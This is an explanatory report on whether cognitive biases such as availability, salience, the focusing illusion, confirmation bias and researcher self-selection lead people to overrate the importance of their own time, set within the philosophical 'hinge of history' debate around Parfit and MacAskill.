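# Cognitive biases that can make one's own time look more pivotal than it is

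## What it means to call a period pivotal

Some philosophers, and some researchers who study threats to human survival, believe that people alive now have exceptional influence over the future. This idea is usually called the "hinge of history", a phrase from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Critics reply, among other things, that people are poor judges of the importance of their own time, and that several well-known cognitive biases would lead them to overrate it. How much this objection should lower confidence in the claim depends on what the claim is, and its defenders have not all meant the same thing.

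Parfit made the claim repeatedly. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that the next few centuries "will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote "We live during the hinge of history", adding that the world had never changed so fast and that humanity, if it acted wisely, would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period". In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union he went further, saying that if the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe, because only humans could found a civilisation that spread through the galaxy and lasted for billions of years.

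William MacAskill (2020) collected these passages in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, a chapter for a volume on Parfit's legacy, and remarked that in print Parfit "simply asserts" the claim while discussing other topics. That is a little severe, since the 2011 passage gives the outline of a reason, and Parfit (2017) wrote in the third volume of *On What Matters* that humanity's descendants could end the risks to its survival by spreading through the galaxy. But MacAskill is right that Parfit never set out the case for and against. Parfit came closest in the talk, where he observed that a large asteroid could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, and that the danger would ease once people had settled others.

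MacAskill needed a more precise term than "important" or "critical" to test the claim. He defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that one unit of resources does if someone spends it directly at that time. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives counts as a hundred lives. "Directly" excludes investment, which for him includes both financial saving and time spent recruiting other impartial altruists. Otherwise an earlier generation could always come out ahead by saving, since a sum grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries at a real return of 5 per cent a year. He chose this definition because he wants to know whether people who care about the far future should spend their money now or pass it on. In an earlier version, the forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he expressed the same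 idea as a preference, where one time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to an altruist living in the first, who must spend it directly. A footnote defines the unit as a megajoule of usable energy, which might be grain in one age and oil in another.

This definition separates four things that people often confuse: an eventful time, a dangerous time, a time when much is decided, and a time when a person can knowingly do unusual good. A great deal can happen in a period without giving any one person much leverage. MacAskill allows that the 20th century may have been a bigger deal than the 17th, but a single altruist might have had more direct effect in the 17th, when a fifth as many people were alive. Danger does not guarantee leverage either. If extinction risk were high and nobody could lower it, knowing about the risk would not help anyone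 decide what to do.

A period can also settle the future without the people in it knowing. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who has the chance to shape the course of the human race and no way of knowing it. He is willing to call that time pivotal, but not influential, because the hunter-gatherer could not have turned resources into expected good. Influentialness also does not depend on results. If someone in 1910 knew what Adolf Hitler would go on to do, had the opportunity to turn him away from politics, and chose not to, that person was highly influential in MacAskill's sense despite changing nothing. This example depends on the foreknowledge, which Hitler's real acquaintances in 1910 lacked, so they were much closer to the hunter-gatherer.

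Most people who call their own age pivotal do not say which sense of the word they mean. They may overestimate how much is happening or how dangerous it is. They may also judge both correctly but then mistakenly assume that somebody must be able to do something about it.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply to MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen (2022) finds two unclear points in MacAskill's definition. The first is whose beliefs count. MacAskill says that the probabilities in "expected good" are our own, yet he ranks educated Europeans of 1600 below us largely because they knew so little. Mogensen suggests asking what those people would have chosen, given their own beliefs, if they had tried to do the most good, and then using our beliefs to value that choice. He offers no similar solution to the second problem, which is how to distinguish spending from investing. MacAskill counts time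 spent recruiting altruists as investment, but he treats the chance to shape the values of 1600, for instance through religious institutions, as a possible source of direct influence. If nobody can say whether such activities are spending or investing, the ranking of times is partly undefined.

### Two views that would make the claim true

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). It refers to a limited period of unusually high extinction risk, followed by much lower risk if humanity survives. Sagan thought species on many worlds might go through such a period after science gives them the power to destroy themselves. Some limit that power and survive, and others perish. On Earth, he noted, the ability to wipe ourselves out arrived together with the ability to travel to other planets, within a few centuries of a 4.5-billion-year history. "Our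 leverage on the future is high just now," he concluded. He granted that the residents of any epoch doubtless feel a "temporal chauvinism", but held that the present really is special. The philosopher Toby Ord developed the view at length in *The Precipice* (2020), where he calls the growing gap between humanity's power and its wisdom "unsustainable". He argues that over the next few centuries people will either act decisively or, in all likelihood, lose their long-term potential. In a Future of Life Institute interview about the book, Ord put natural risks to human survival below about 1 in 1,000 per century. He estimates the total existential risk this century, meaning the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about one in six.

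Value lock-in is an event after which one set of values controls the future indefinitely. MacAskill associates the best-known version with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, who expect the event to come with machines more intelligent than humans. By his account of their reasoning, an artificial agent that could improve its own intelligence would get better at doing so, and might surpass the rest of humanity combined within days or weeks. Its goals, or the preferences of any people who managed to control it, would then determine how every resource within reach was used. In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls this "probably the last challenge we will ever face". MacAskill credits the researcher Carl Shulman with a more general version, in which the turning point comes when some generation learns to engineer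 the motivations of the next, whether through AI, genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing.

Neither view on its own places the hinge in the present. If extinction risk is high now but will be higher later, the later period may matter more. If the risk never falls, humanity probably has no long future to protect. Anyone who argues from lock-in has to show when it will happen as well as how. In his post, MacAskill quotes C. S. Lewis, who imagined in *The Abolition of Man* one dominant age with the power to make its descendants what it pleases. For the sake of argument, Lewis placed that age in the hundredth century.

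### Strong and weak forms

In the 2019 post MacAskill examines the strongest version of the claim, that this is the most influential time ever, where a "time" is usually a century. He had the impression that many longtermists he knew (people who judge actions mainly by their effects on the very long run) would give it a probability above 30 per cent. *Hinge of history*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, lists Parfit, Ord and Holden Karnofsky as explicit supporters of a weaker claim, that humanity now has disproportionate influence over the long-term future.

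In the chapter, MacAskill asks about people instead of centuries: whether we are among the most influential people ever, say the top million, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. This report uses "the hinge claim" to mean that, given a very long future, people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. Weakening "the most" to "one of the most" has a limited effect, because a place in the top ten is ten times as likely in advance as first place but still very unlikely if the future is long enough.

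MacAskill also argues against falling back on the weaker claim that ours is an enormously influential time, though perhaps not the most influential. If a later time is more influential, an altruist has reason to save resources for it. The view he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky also can't be weakened in this way, because it holds that the arrival of superintelligence is decisive for all of civilisation after it.

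Greg Lewis, a commenter on the post, suggested a different way to weaken the claim. Nobody can count on sending resources a million years ahead, so only the reachable future matters in practice. MacAskill therefore states a restricted claim, that we are among the most influential of the people who will live over the next thousand years. This compares us with billions or hundreds of billions of people instead of trillions upon trillions, so the claim starts out far more plausible. It is also harder to argue for, because the usual grounds for thinking the present special are that civilisation is young, occupies one planet and is growing unusually fast, and these would probably hold about as well for someone alive two centuries from now. They could be excellent evidence that this millennium is exceptional while providing almost none that this generation is.

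MacAskill acknowledges that part of this does not apply to Parfit, who spoke of the next few centuries. Mogensen also argues that Parfit considers the period critical because survival is in doubt, whereas MacAskill's wording assumes a vast future. Anyone who knew the hinge claim to be true in that wording would see no urgency in reducing extinction risk this century. MacAskill suggests that Parfit would accept a conditional version, that we are among the most influential people ever *if* civilisation survives the next few centuries. This version is closer to what Parfit wrote, and the choice of wording also affects how improbable the claim is to begin with.

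### Bias and false positives

A bias is a systematic tendency to err in one direction. A cook might misread a kitchen scale once by mistake, but a scale that always shows 50 grams too much is biased, and weighing the flour again will not help. The difference matters most when many people share a judgement. Independent mistakes about the importance of the present would tend to cancel out across a large group, because some people would rate it too high and others too low. A shared bias does not cancel out, so agreement among people who have it is weak evidence that they are right.

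The damage a bias does depends on how rare pivotal periods are, and the arithmetic is the same as for a medical test. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000. That figure is the prior, the probability one gives to a claim before counting the evidence. Suppose a test detects every case but also comes back positive for 5 per cent of healthy people, which is its false-positive rate. Among 100,000 people, all 100 who have the disease test positive, and so do 4,995 of the 99,900 who are healthy. The probability that a person who tests positive has the disease is therefore 100 in 5,095, or about 2 per cent.

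The Bayes factor is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 100 per cent against 5 per cent, or 20. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 20 gives 20 to 999, which is the same 2 per cent. So the test is decent evidence, and a positive result is still almost always wrong. To bring the chance of disease up to one half, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. (A footnote in MacAskill's chapter defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, divided by the probability of its negation. Those are the posterior odds, which equal the Bayes factor only when the prior is one half. The calculations in his text follow the ordinary definition.)

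For the hinge claim, the present seeming pivotal corresponds to a positive test result. The false-positive rate is the chance that a period that is not pivotal seems pivotal to the people living in it, and biases matter because they raise this rate. If nearly every generation would believe it was at a turning point whether or not it was, the belief has a Bayes factor close to 1 and is almost no evidence that a generation is at one. The analogy is imperfect because a clinic can measure its false-positive rate by testing people it knows to be healthy, but nobody can be sure which past periods were pivotal when most of the future that would settle the question has not happened yet.

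In a 2019 post, MacAskill gives three reasons to suspect that people overrate the importance of their own time. First, the importance of present events is salient (it draws attention), while people take past events for granted and cannot picture future technologies and institutions. Second, those who want the world to do more about extinction risk, including MacAskill, have a motive to overstate how pivotal the present is. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, weigh or recall evidence in favour of what one already believes, makes this overstatement hard to notice. Third, people have often misjudged the importance of historical developments, for example by thinking new technologies such as the train and the bicycle more dangerous than they were. MacAskill calls these examples anecdotes and would like someone to investigate the question properly.

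## Salience and availability: why the present is easier to weigh than other times

People live in the present and have to reconstruct or imagine every other time. MacAskill's first reason for suspecting bias, salience, rests on this difference. In his chapter, he adds that the difficulty is smaller for past events than for future ones, and that the past is hard to assess partly because its social settings are unfamiliar. The only evidence he gives there for the salience point is a speech in which the Qin dynasty philosopher Li Si urged his ruler to seize "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

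Because the argument compares the present with other times, someone could judge the present correctly and still rank it wrongly. A judge who has tasted only one of the 30 cakes in a competition may be right about that cake, but she cannot yet award the prize, and tasting the same cake more carefully will not help. Likewise, a better estimate of how much people can do about today's risks does not settle whether people in the 24th century will be able to do more.

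People who cannot picture future centuries, and so give them no weight, can greatly overestimate the chance that no later century will be more influential than their own. Suppose each future century has a 5 per cent chance of being more influential than this one, and that these chances are independent. The chance that none of them is more influential is about 60 per cent if there are ten future centuries, but about 0.6 per cent if there are a hundred.

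Defenders of the hinge claim can object that the chances are not independent. On the time-of-perils and value lock-in views, what happens soon determines whether later centuries exist at all, or whose values govern them, so it is wrong to multiply the chances. People who believe in lock-in rely on an argument that little will be left to decide by the 30th century, not on how easily they can picture it. Salience could still distort that argument, for instance by making the lock-in date seem near, or by making it hard to think of ways in which later people might undo the result. But a critic would have to show which premises the bias affects, not just that the future is hard to imagine.

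Psychologists have studied several effects that might explain what MacAskill calls salience. These effects are easy to confuse, and some support his argument better than others.

### Ease of recall

The availability heuristic is judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, tested it in ten studies. In one, people heard a recording of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who then judged whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. The famous names were also easier to remember. Other listeners, who tried to write down the names, recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others.

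In a better-known study from the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of a word. Among words of three or more letters, all five appear more often in third place. But 105 people said "first" for most of them, presumably because it is much easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in third place, like "acknowledge". The result also held when each person judged only one letter, and when different people judged the two positions.

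Only eight consonants are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, and Tversky and Kahneman picked their five from those eight. For the other consonants, the same shortcut would have given the right answer. Tversky and Kahneman themselves say that frequent things are generally easier to recall, which is why the shortcut is useful. The experiment therefore shows that ease of recall can mislead people, but it doesn't measure how often this happens outside the laboratory.

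Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, came closer to ordinary life by asking about things that people know mainly from hearsay and the news. They arranged 41 causes of death in 106 pairs and asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, which cause in each pair killed more Americans, and by what ratio. At the time, strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 per cent of the students and 23 per cent of the League members chose strokes. On average, the students estimated that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes.

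In a later experiment, the researchers told a group of volunteers that motor accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from the other causes. The average estimate was 688 deaths a year for tornadoes, which actually killed about 90, and 769 for asthma, which actually killed 1,886.

These answers mix two errors. People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, whatever the causes were. They also overestimated some causes compared with others that were about equally common, and only this second error has much to do with salience. To explain it, Lichtenstein and colleagues counted the deaths reported in 184 days of Eugene's daily newspaper. Homicides appeared 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide killed more people. The number of reported deaths correlated with the second error at 0.59 in one group of volunteers and 0.56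 in another, higher than any of the seven other measures they tried. These correlations account for roughly a third of the variation. The correlations can't show that the newspaper caused the error, since editors may print more about deaths that everybody already finds striking.

Availability could also affect how people compare historical periods. Newspapers cover the current year every day and the year 1650 hardly ever, so people who judge a period by the events that come to mind will think of far more from their own. But this would only make the present look eventful, not influential in MacAskill's sense.

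People also did fairly well at the task, with average estimates that correlated with the true death rates at about 0.9. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because the true rates differed by a factor of more than 800,000, and someone could get a high correlation just by knowing that cancer kills more people than botulism. If judgements about history work the same way, people may be able to tell a momentous century from an uneventful one but not to rank two momentous ones, and the hinge claim requires such a ranking.

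### Attention and causal credit

Salience also affects whom people hold responsible for an outcome. An observer who sits facing one of two people in a conversation tends to rate that person as more influential than the other. *Illusory causation* (2002) describes the general finding, that people give too much causal credit to whatever is salient or the focus of their attention, as "quite robust and generalizable". Its four further studies of why this happens support the idea that an observer's literal point of view affects how they first perceive the scene, so the distortion starts before they make a judgement.

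In one respect this is the best match for the hinge claim, which is also about who can affect an outcome. But in a conversation both speakers are present, so a second observer on the other side of the table would make the opposite mistake, and averaging the two judgments would remove most of the error. Everyone now alive sees the present up close, and nobody sees the 30th century that way, so asking more people will not correct the error, if there is one.

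### The focusing illusion

Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, studied what they call a focusing illusion. People can give too much importance to the part of something they are thinking about, even if they know the facts. The study surveyed 1,993 students, about half at two universities in the Midwest and half at two in Southern California. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life on a scale from −5 to +5. Others rated the satisfaction they would expect of a student with their own values and interests at one of the other universities.

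After adjustment for sex, ethnicity and other factors, the two regions' ratings of their own lives differed by only 0.01 points. Yet students in both regions expected Californians to be happier, by 0.57 points according to the Midwesterners and 0.64 according to the Californians. Californians really were more satisfied with their climate, by 2.35 points, but the students were mistaken in thinking this would make much difference to how people felt about their lives as a whole.

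Econlib (2010) quotes the paper's wider conclusion that people find it "difficult or impossible to simultaneously allocate appropriate weights" to what they are focusing on and to everything else. This sounds like the evidence a critic of the hinge claim needs. Someone thinking hard about nuclear weapons or engineered viruses would overrate the importance of the present and underrate whatever they weren't thinking about.

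But the California students made this mistake when they imagined a life somewhere else and picked out the feature that made it different, not when they rated their own lives. Schkade and Kahneman found something similar when they asked 119 students about people with paraplegia. Those who had never known a paraplegic thought bad moods would outnumber good ones, by 43 per cent to 32, while those who had a paraplegic friend or relative thought the reverse, by 53 per cent to 20. If this applies directly to history, people should exaggerate what was distinctive about other centuries, such as the plague in the 14th, and see their own more or less in proportion.

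To get the opposite result, something has to make people attend to what is new about their own time. The question "Is this the most important century?" might do that by itself. Whether a question has this effect seems to depend on how direct it is. Schkade and Kahneman told half of their participants that the survey was about climate, and this did not change how important participants said the climate was. But they also describe an earlier study in which students reported how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers correlated at only 0.12 when the happiness question came first, but at 0.66 when the dating question came first.

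Schkade and Kahneman also describe a study by Loewenstein and Frederick that compares different times. One group predicted how various changes would affect their well-being over the next ten years, and another group said how matching changes had affected them over the past ten. People expected far more from the future changes than they reported from the past ones. This is a small-scale version of taking the past for granted, and the same tendency may affect people who think the next few decades will be decisive. However, the study concerns private happiness within a single life, which is very different from the fate of civilisation. Schkade and Kahneman originally wanted to know how accurately people could predict the effect of a changed climate on the well-being of future generations. They suspected that a focusing illusion would lead people to exaggerate the harm by underestimating how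 well their descendants would adapt.

### Recency and chronocentrism

Recent events are easier to remember than old ones, all else being equal. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) quote Kates, who studied people living on flood plains and found them "very much prisoners of their experience". The floods they had recently been through seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. But field surveys by Kates and other geographers, as Lichtenstein and colleagues summarise them, found that people often misjudged natural hazards but were more accurate when the last major one was recent. That fits MacAskill's argument rather well, because people may judge what they have just lived through accurately and still be poor judges of everything they would need to compare it with.

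Researchers can look for a bias towards recent events by asking people to name the most important events in history and counting how many fall within living memory. A list crowded with recent events would suggest a bias but would not prove that anyone had made a mistake. Respondents may take "important" to mean important to them, and a recent war or invention may well affect their lives more than a battle in 1200 BC. More people have also been alive in recent centuries, so more important events may have happened then. A fair list would give every century the same number of places only if every century had been equally important, which is the point in dispute.

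Chronocentrism is the belief that one's own time is special compared with others. The term describes this belief without explaining it or showing that it is false. People might hold the belief because the present is more salient to them, because of vanity, or because they have a good reason to think the present really is special. Saying that somebody believes the present is pivotal because of chronocentrism therefore explains very little.

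In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer argues against commentators who expect AI to bring about the most consequential revolution in history. He urges them to assume that they do not live at an especially important time, just as astronomers assume that Earth has no special place in the universe. Part of his case is that human psychology gives us "every reason to overestimate the importance of our own time". He calls our presentism and chauvinism "nearly universal and quite potent", but cites no experiment for this. He argues that we understand everything through our own consciousness, which always keeps our selves in the foreground. He also suspects that some people need their times to be important because they want to be important themselves. Neither explanation is the same as salience, which would make the present easier to weigh than the 24th century even for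 someone with no vanity.

The other part of deBoer's case is arithmetic. He supposes that humans will exist for 300,000 years and that a long life lasts 100, and concludes that one lifetime is about 0.33 per cent of the total. The correct figure is 0.033 per cent, which strengthens his case. But it may be better to count people than years. DeBoer himself mentions that about 7 per cent of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. That share is some 200 times larger, although it leaves out everyone still to be born and will shrink if humanity lasts. One of his readers replied that the odds of the present being special should then be nearer 7 per cent. The average century is also a poor guide to this one if there is specific evidence about this one. The same reader compared deBoer's argument to reassuring airline passengers with accident statistics after a wing has come off, with the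 invention of nuclear weapons as the lost wing.

Another reader objected that history is all turning points, and that nobody could name an uneventful century. If that is correct, people in every age who thought a lot was at stake may have been right. Their mistake, if they made one, was to suppose that less was at stake in other ages, which they couldn't see.

### A measured illusion about the present and the past

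The research that comes closest to testing such a comparison is about morals. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert studied whether people are right to think that others are becoming less kind and honest. They collected 235 surveys with over 574,000 responses and found that people overwhelmingly believe morals are declining, as Mastroianni described in an article republished by the Khaleej Times. Respondents have said so in all 59 countries where anyone has asked, and at least since pollsters first asked in 1949.

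Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked for signs of the decline in another 140 surveys, with nearly 12 million responses, in which people had answered questions about the present, such as whether others had treated them with respect the day before or how often they met with incivility at work. The answers did not change meaningfully over the years. Americans rated the current state of morality almost the same in 2002 as in 2020, while reporting every year that it was getting worse. The ratings could have hidden a real decline if people lowered their standards as behaviour got worse, but evidence from laboratory games makes this less likely. Other researchers had found that cooperation between strangers in these games rose by 8 percentage points over 61 years. When Mastroianni and Gilbert asked people to guess the change, participants guessed a fall of 9 points.

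Mastroianni's explanation combines two effects. People hear and talk mostly about others' bad behaviour, so the present always looks bad. Bad memories also lose their emotional force faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it did at the time. Together these effects would create an impression of decline even if nothing had changed. The explanation also fits the finding that people don't see this decline in those they know personally, about whom they hear mostly good things. It fits, too, with people's belief that the decline began around the time they were born, and that people were steadily virtuous in the decades before.

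This is much better evidence than an analogy with lists of names, because it involves a large-scale comparison between the present and the past, with an independent check on who is right. It shows that almost everybody can make the same mistake about how their time compares with earlier ones, and keep making it for 70 years.

This finding isn't evidence that people think the present is more *important* than it is. The participants thought their time was worse, and a worse time could just as easily offer less leverage as more. The explanation is also hard to apply to the hinge claim, because it depends on personal memory and the illusion seems not to extend to the years before the respondent was born. The hinge claim compares the present with the 17th century, which nobody remembers, and with centuries that haven't happened yet. Of Mastroianni's two effects, only the steady exposure to alarming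 news could affect that comparison.

### Futures that make good stories

At the end of their paper, Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge the likelihood of a unique event by trying to construct a story that leads to it. The event seems probable if they think of several stories or one very compelling one, and impossible or nearly so if they think of none. They add that people tend to consider only simple stories in which few things change at once, and that having one compelling story makes it harder to think of others. Of the psychological work discussed here, this comes closest to MacAskill's point about the future. Anyone can tell a story about how the next 50 years might go wrong, but nobody can tell one about a crisis in the year 2700 that depends on an institution not yet invented, so that century seems to have no crises. But Tversky and Kahneman present this idea as speculation,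 and their ten studies all concerned questions with a countable answer.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, points out that most people encounter ideas about the future mainly in films, novels and television. If these shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the probability of futures that make for a good story, which he calls the good-story bias. For example, nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out and nothing replaces it, because they would be no fun, while films in which heroes fight off monsters or robot warriors are common. Sudden extinction may be much more probable than such a battle and still seem too far-fetched to take seriously.

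Giving more credence to boring hypotheses, to correct for the bias towards dramatic ones, can make the present look more or less pivotal, depending on which boring hypothesis had been neglected. The hinge claim, that we are alive at the moment that decides everything, makes a better story than the claim that influence is spread fairly evenly over the next ten thousand years, so if dramatic hypotheses seem more plausible than they should, it probably does too. But Bostrom thinks that correcting for the bias would move probability from exciting catastrophes to dull ones, and might even raise the total probability of existential catastrophe.

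Bostrom introduces the bias with "Suppose" and doesn't claim to have shown that it exists. He offers no experiment and calls the data on how people estimate risks ambiguous. In one recent study he cites, the public overestimated a wide range of everyday health risks. In another, the data were consistent with people judging risks rationally, apart from a small distortion caused by the effort of remembering exact figures. In a footnote, he wonders whether people had learned from the earlier research and corrected themselves.

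### From the laboratory to history

Bostrom adds that even firm evidence of bias about personal risks would have to be applied to existential risks with care. Applying it to the hinge claim requires the same care. Many of the people who make that claim have thought about it for years, unlike students answering questions from a list, and it's natural to hope that their knowledge and effort protect them from bias.

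The evidence suggests that it isn't enough for a researcher to know about salience and want to avoid it. The League members in Eugene were among the best-informed citizens in town, and they chose the right cause of death 76.8 per cent of the time, compared with the students' 71.3 per cent. But they were not statistically significantly better than the students at estimating how many times deadlier one cause was than another. Lichtenstein and colleagues also tried explaining to people why they were likely to go wrong, for instance because newspapers cover some deaths much more than others, but people still could not correct their answers. Tversky and Kahneman offered payment for accuracy in the letter study, and it had no effect.

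Presenting a question differently can help more. Tversky and Kahneman showed 73 people a diagram of six rows, each with five Xs and one O. A path through the diagram passes through one symbol in each row, and people were asked whether more paths have six Xs or five Xs and one O. There are 15,625 paths with six Xs and 18,750 with five, but 54 people thought there were more with six. An all-X path is the easiest to trace, so it comes to mind first. Another 82 people got the same problem as a card game. Six players each draw a card from a deck in which five-sixths of the cards bear an X, and people were asked whether all six players or exactly five would get an X more often. Of the 82, 71 correctly chose exactly five.

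The card version states the overall proportion and gives no individual examples to dwell on. Tversky and Kahneman think people then choose the outcome that most resembles the proportion, which is another shortcut but happens to work here. The contrast still suggests that the way an argument about the present begins can affect how people judge it. If it opens with a detailed scenario for some catastrophe, people may judge by how easily they can follow the scenario. Starting with the number of people or centuries being compared, as MacAskill does when he begins from a prior, puts the proportion first. That may reduce the effect of availability, though it doesn't establish what the right prior is.

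The greatest difficulty in applying these experiments to eras is that nobody has measured the true influence of each century. The experiments had right answers, so researchers could count deaths from asthma, or words with K in third place, and see how far off people's judgements were. Nations would be easier to study than eras, because researchers can ask people in many countries what share of world history their own nation accounts for. If the answers add up to more than 100 per cent, people in at least some countries are overrating their own, whatever the true shares are. The same test can't be run on eras, because it would require surveying people in past and future centuries. Old surveys could provide a weaker test. If people in 1960, 1990 and 2020 had all called their own time more decisive than the time before, but had given it the same rating each time, the pattern would match the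 one Mastroianni and Gilbert found for morals.

None of the experiments described here had people compare the influence of their own era with that of another, and neither MacAskill nor deBoer cites one that did. The claim that salience leads people to overrate their own time therefore rests on analogy. The analogy is strongest for people's tendency to give causal credit to whatever they can see and for Tversky and Kahneman's conjecture about futures nobody can imagine, and weakest for the focusing illusion, which, read literally, predicts the opposite. The studies make it reasonable to expect that people will sometimes wrongly judge their own period to be pivotal, but the data can't be used to estimate how often.

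## Confirmation bias, persuasion and self-selection in existential-risk research

Salience should affect almost everyone, but the hinge claim comes mainly from a small group of people who have spent years studying threats to human survival. MacAskill's second reason for suspecting bias concerns this group, in which he includes himself and Parfit. He calls it confirmation bias, but it combines two claims. One is that people who want more action against extinction risk benefit if others believe the risk is high. The other is that people in general, once they have reached a conclusion, gather arguments for it instead of weighing both sides. Researchers' estimates could also be too high without any faulty reasoning if the people who choose to work on extinction risk are those who already found the arguments persuasive.

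### The motive to persuade

The gain from persuading others depends on a difference in values. People who care deeply about the far future would want strong action even if the chance of extinction were one in a thousand, because so much is at stake. Other people might ignore a risk that small but act on a one-in-five chance. Someone with MacAskill's values would therefore think it good for these other people to believe the higher figure, even if it was false.

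This is a motive to say that the risk is high, which is different from a motive to believe it. A campaigner could privately put the risk at 1 per cent and tell journalists it was 10 per cent. The exaggeration would distort researchers' own beliefs only if campaigners came to believe their publicity, or if newcomers learned about the subject from it. Still, the most useful message for campaigners is that the danger is great and people alive now can prevent it, which is close to the hinge claim. Saying that extinction is certain would not help them, since nobody would bother to act.

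MacAskill offers no evidence that researchers do exaggerate, and some may see little need to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that included a group who thought an AI catastrophe this century unlikely. One member of that group wrote that policymakers should respond to a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying just as they would to a 25 per cent chance. If most people thought like this, campaigners would have little to gain by inflating the probability. But people who volunteer to spend weeks discussing catastrophes probably take small risks more seriously than most voters do.

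### Confirmation bias without a motive

People can favour what they already believe even when they have nothing to gain from it. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each set, he told them whether it fitted. People typically guessed something like "numbers that go up by two", tried sets such as 8, 10, 12 that agreed with their guess, and then announced the wrong rule. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because that set breaks the guessed rule but fits the real one.

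Trying examples that fit a guess can reveal that the guess is too broad, but it fails in Wason's task because the guess there is too narrow. Someone who suspects that the present is pivotal can make the same mistake by searching the present for new dangers and difficult choices, and finding plenty. That search can't show whether other centuries have just as many. To find out, they would have to search periods they believe were unimportant.

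In motivated reasoning, a person's wishes push them towards a particular conclusion. Wason's participants had no reason to want one rule more than another, so their mistakes were not motivated. Motivated reasoning can also work against an existing belief, as when a patient who has just had bad news looks for reasons to doubt the test. In a 1990 review, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that would seem reasonable to a neutral observer. If so, clever and well-informed people may be especially good at motivated reasoning, because they can justify more conclusions.

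Motivated reasoning could bias researchers' estimates of existential risk in either direction. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, so wishful thinking should make researchers underestimate the risk, but they may also want their work to matter or want to agree with colleagues they admire. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a researcher who studied cognitive biases for a US intelligence programme before moving to AI safety, treats motivated reasoning as only one source of confirmation bias. Other sources include differences in prior beliefs and a tendency to discount evidence, and the essay describes these effects as partly rational.

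A 1979 experiment shows why it is hard to separate rational judgment from bias. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students who supported or opposed capital punishment descriptions of two studies, one finding that it deterred murder and the other that it did not. The psychologists had invented both studies and varied which method went with which result. Students on each side thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted and more convincing, and said they held their original views more strongly after reading both.

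Rating the two studies differently need not be a mistake, because good grounds for a belief are also grounds for doubting evidence against it. Suppose a student is 90 per cent sure that capital punishment does not deter murder. She thinks that any study is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and that a sound study gives the right answer while a flawed one is right half the time. If a study finds no deterrent effect, she should now think it 64 per cent likely to be sound. If it finds an effect, she should think it only 17 per cent likely to be sound.

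However, this does not justify a stronger belief after reading both studies. The agreeable study should raise the student's confidence from 90 to about 96 per cent, and the disagreeable one should bring it back to 90. Students who finished more confident than they started were more confident than the rational defence allows, at least if the two studies were equally good.

MacAskill relies on the same kind of reasoning. He starts from a very low prior for the hinge claim, so he distrusts arguments that lead to it. Both critics and defenders of the claim are therefore entitled to examine unwelcome evidence more closely, provided they have good reasons for their prior beliefs and do not count their suspicion as further evidence.

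### Who becomes a researcher

Suppose 1,000 people read the case for a high extinction risk this century. They all reason equally well, but the evidence is unclear, so their estimates vary widely. The median is 2 per cent, and 50 people arrive at more than 15 per cent. If those 50 become researchers and the rest do something else, a survey of the field will find that every researcher puts the risk above 15 per cent.

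This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by who enters a sample. Among the original 1,000 readers, independent mistakes would tend to cancel out. Among the researchers, they can add up to a shared error, and averaging the researchers' answers does not remove it because most of the readers who guessed low now work on something else. Agreement within the field is then weaker evidence than it looks, even if everyone in it has treated opposing arguments fairly.

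The 50 might also be right. If the case for a high risk is sound but difficult, the people who understand it best may be the most likely to enter the field. Similar self-selection happens in other fields. People who think earthquakes are unimportant rarely become seismologists, and that isn't a reason to dismiss seismology. But earthquakes happen often enough for seismologists to find out when they are wrong. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback", where it is also hard to find short-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome. A field that starts with unrepresentative opinions could therefore keep them for a long time.

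### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

One way to look for such distortions is to compare specialists with capable outsiders and let them argue. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts in subjects related to existential risk and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions over short periods. (A post on the AI results by the institute and Rose Hadshar gives these two numbers the other way round, but its tables list answers from 88 superforecasters.)

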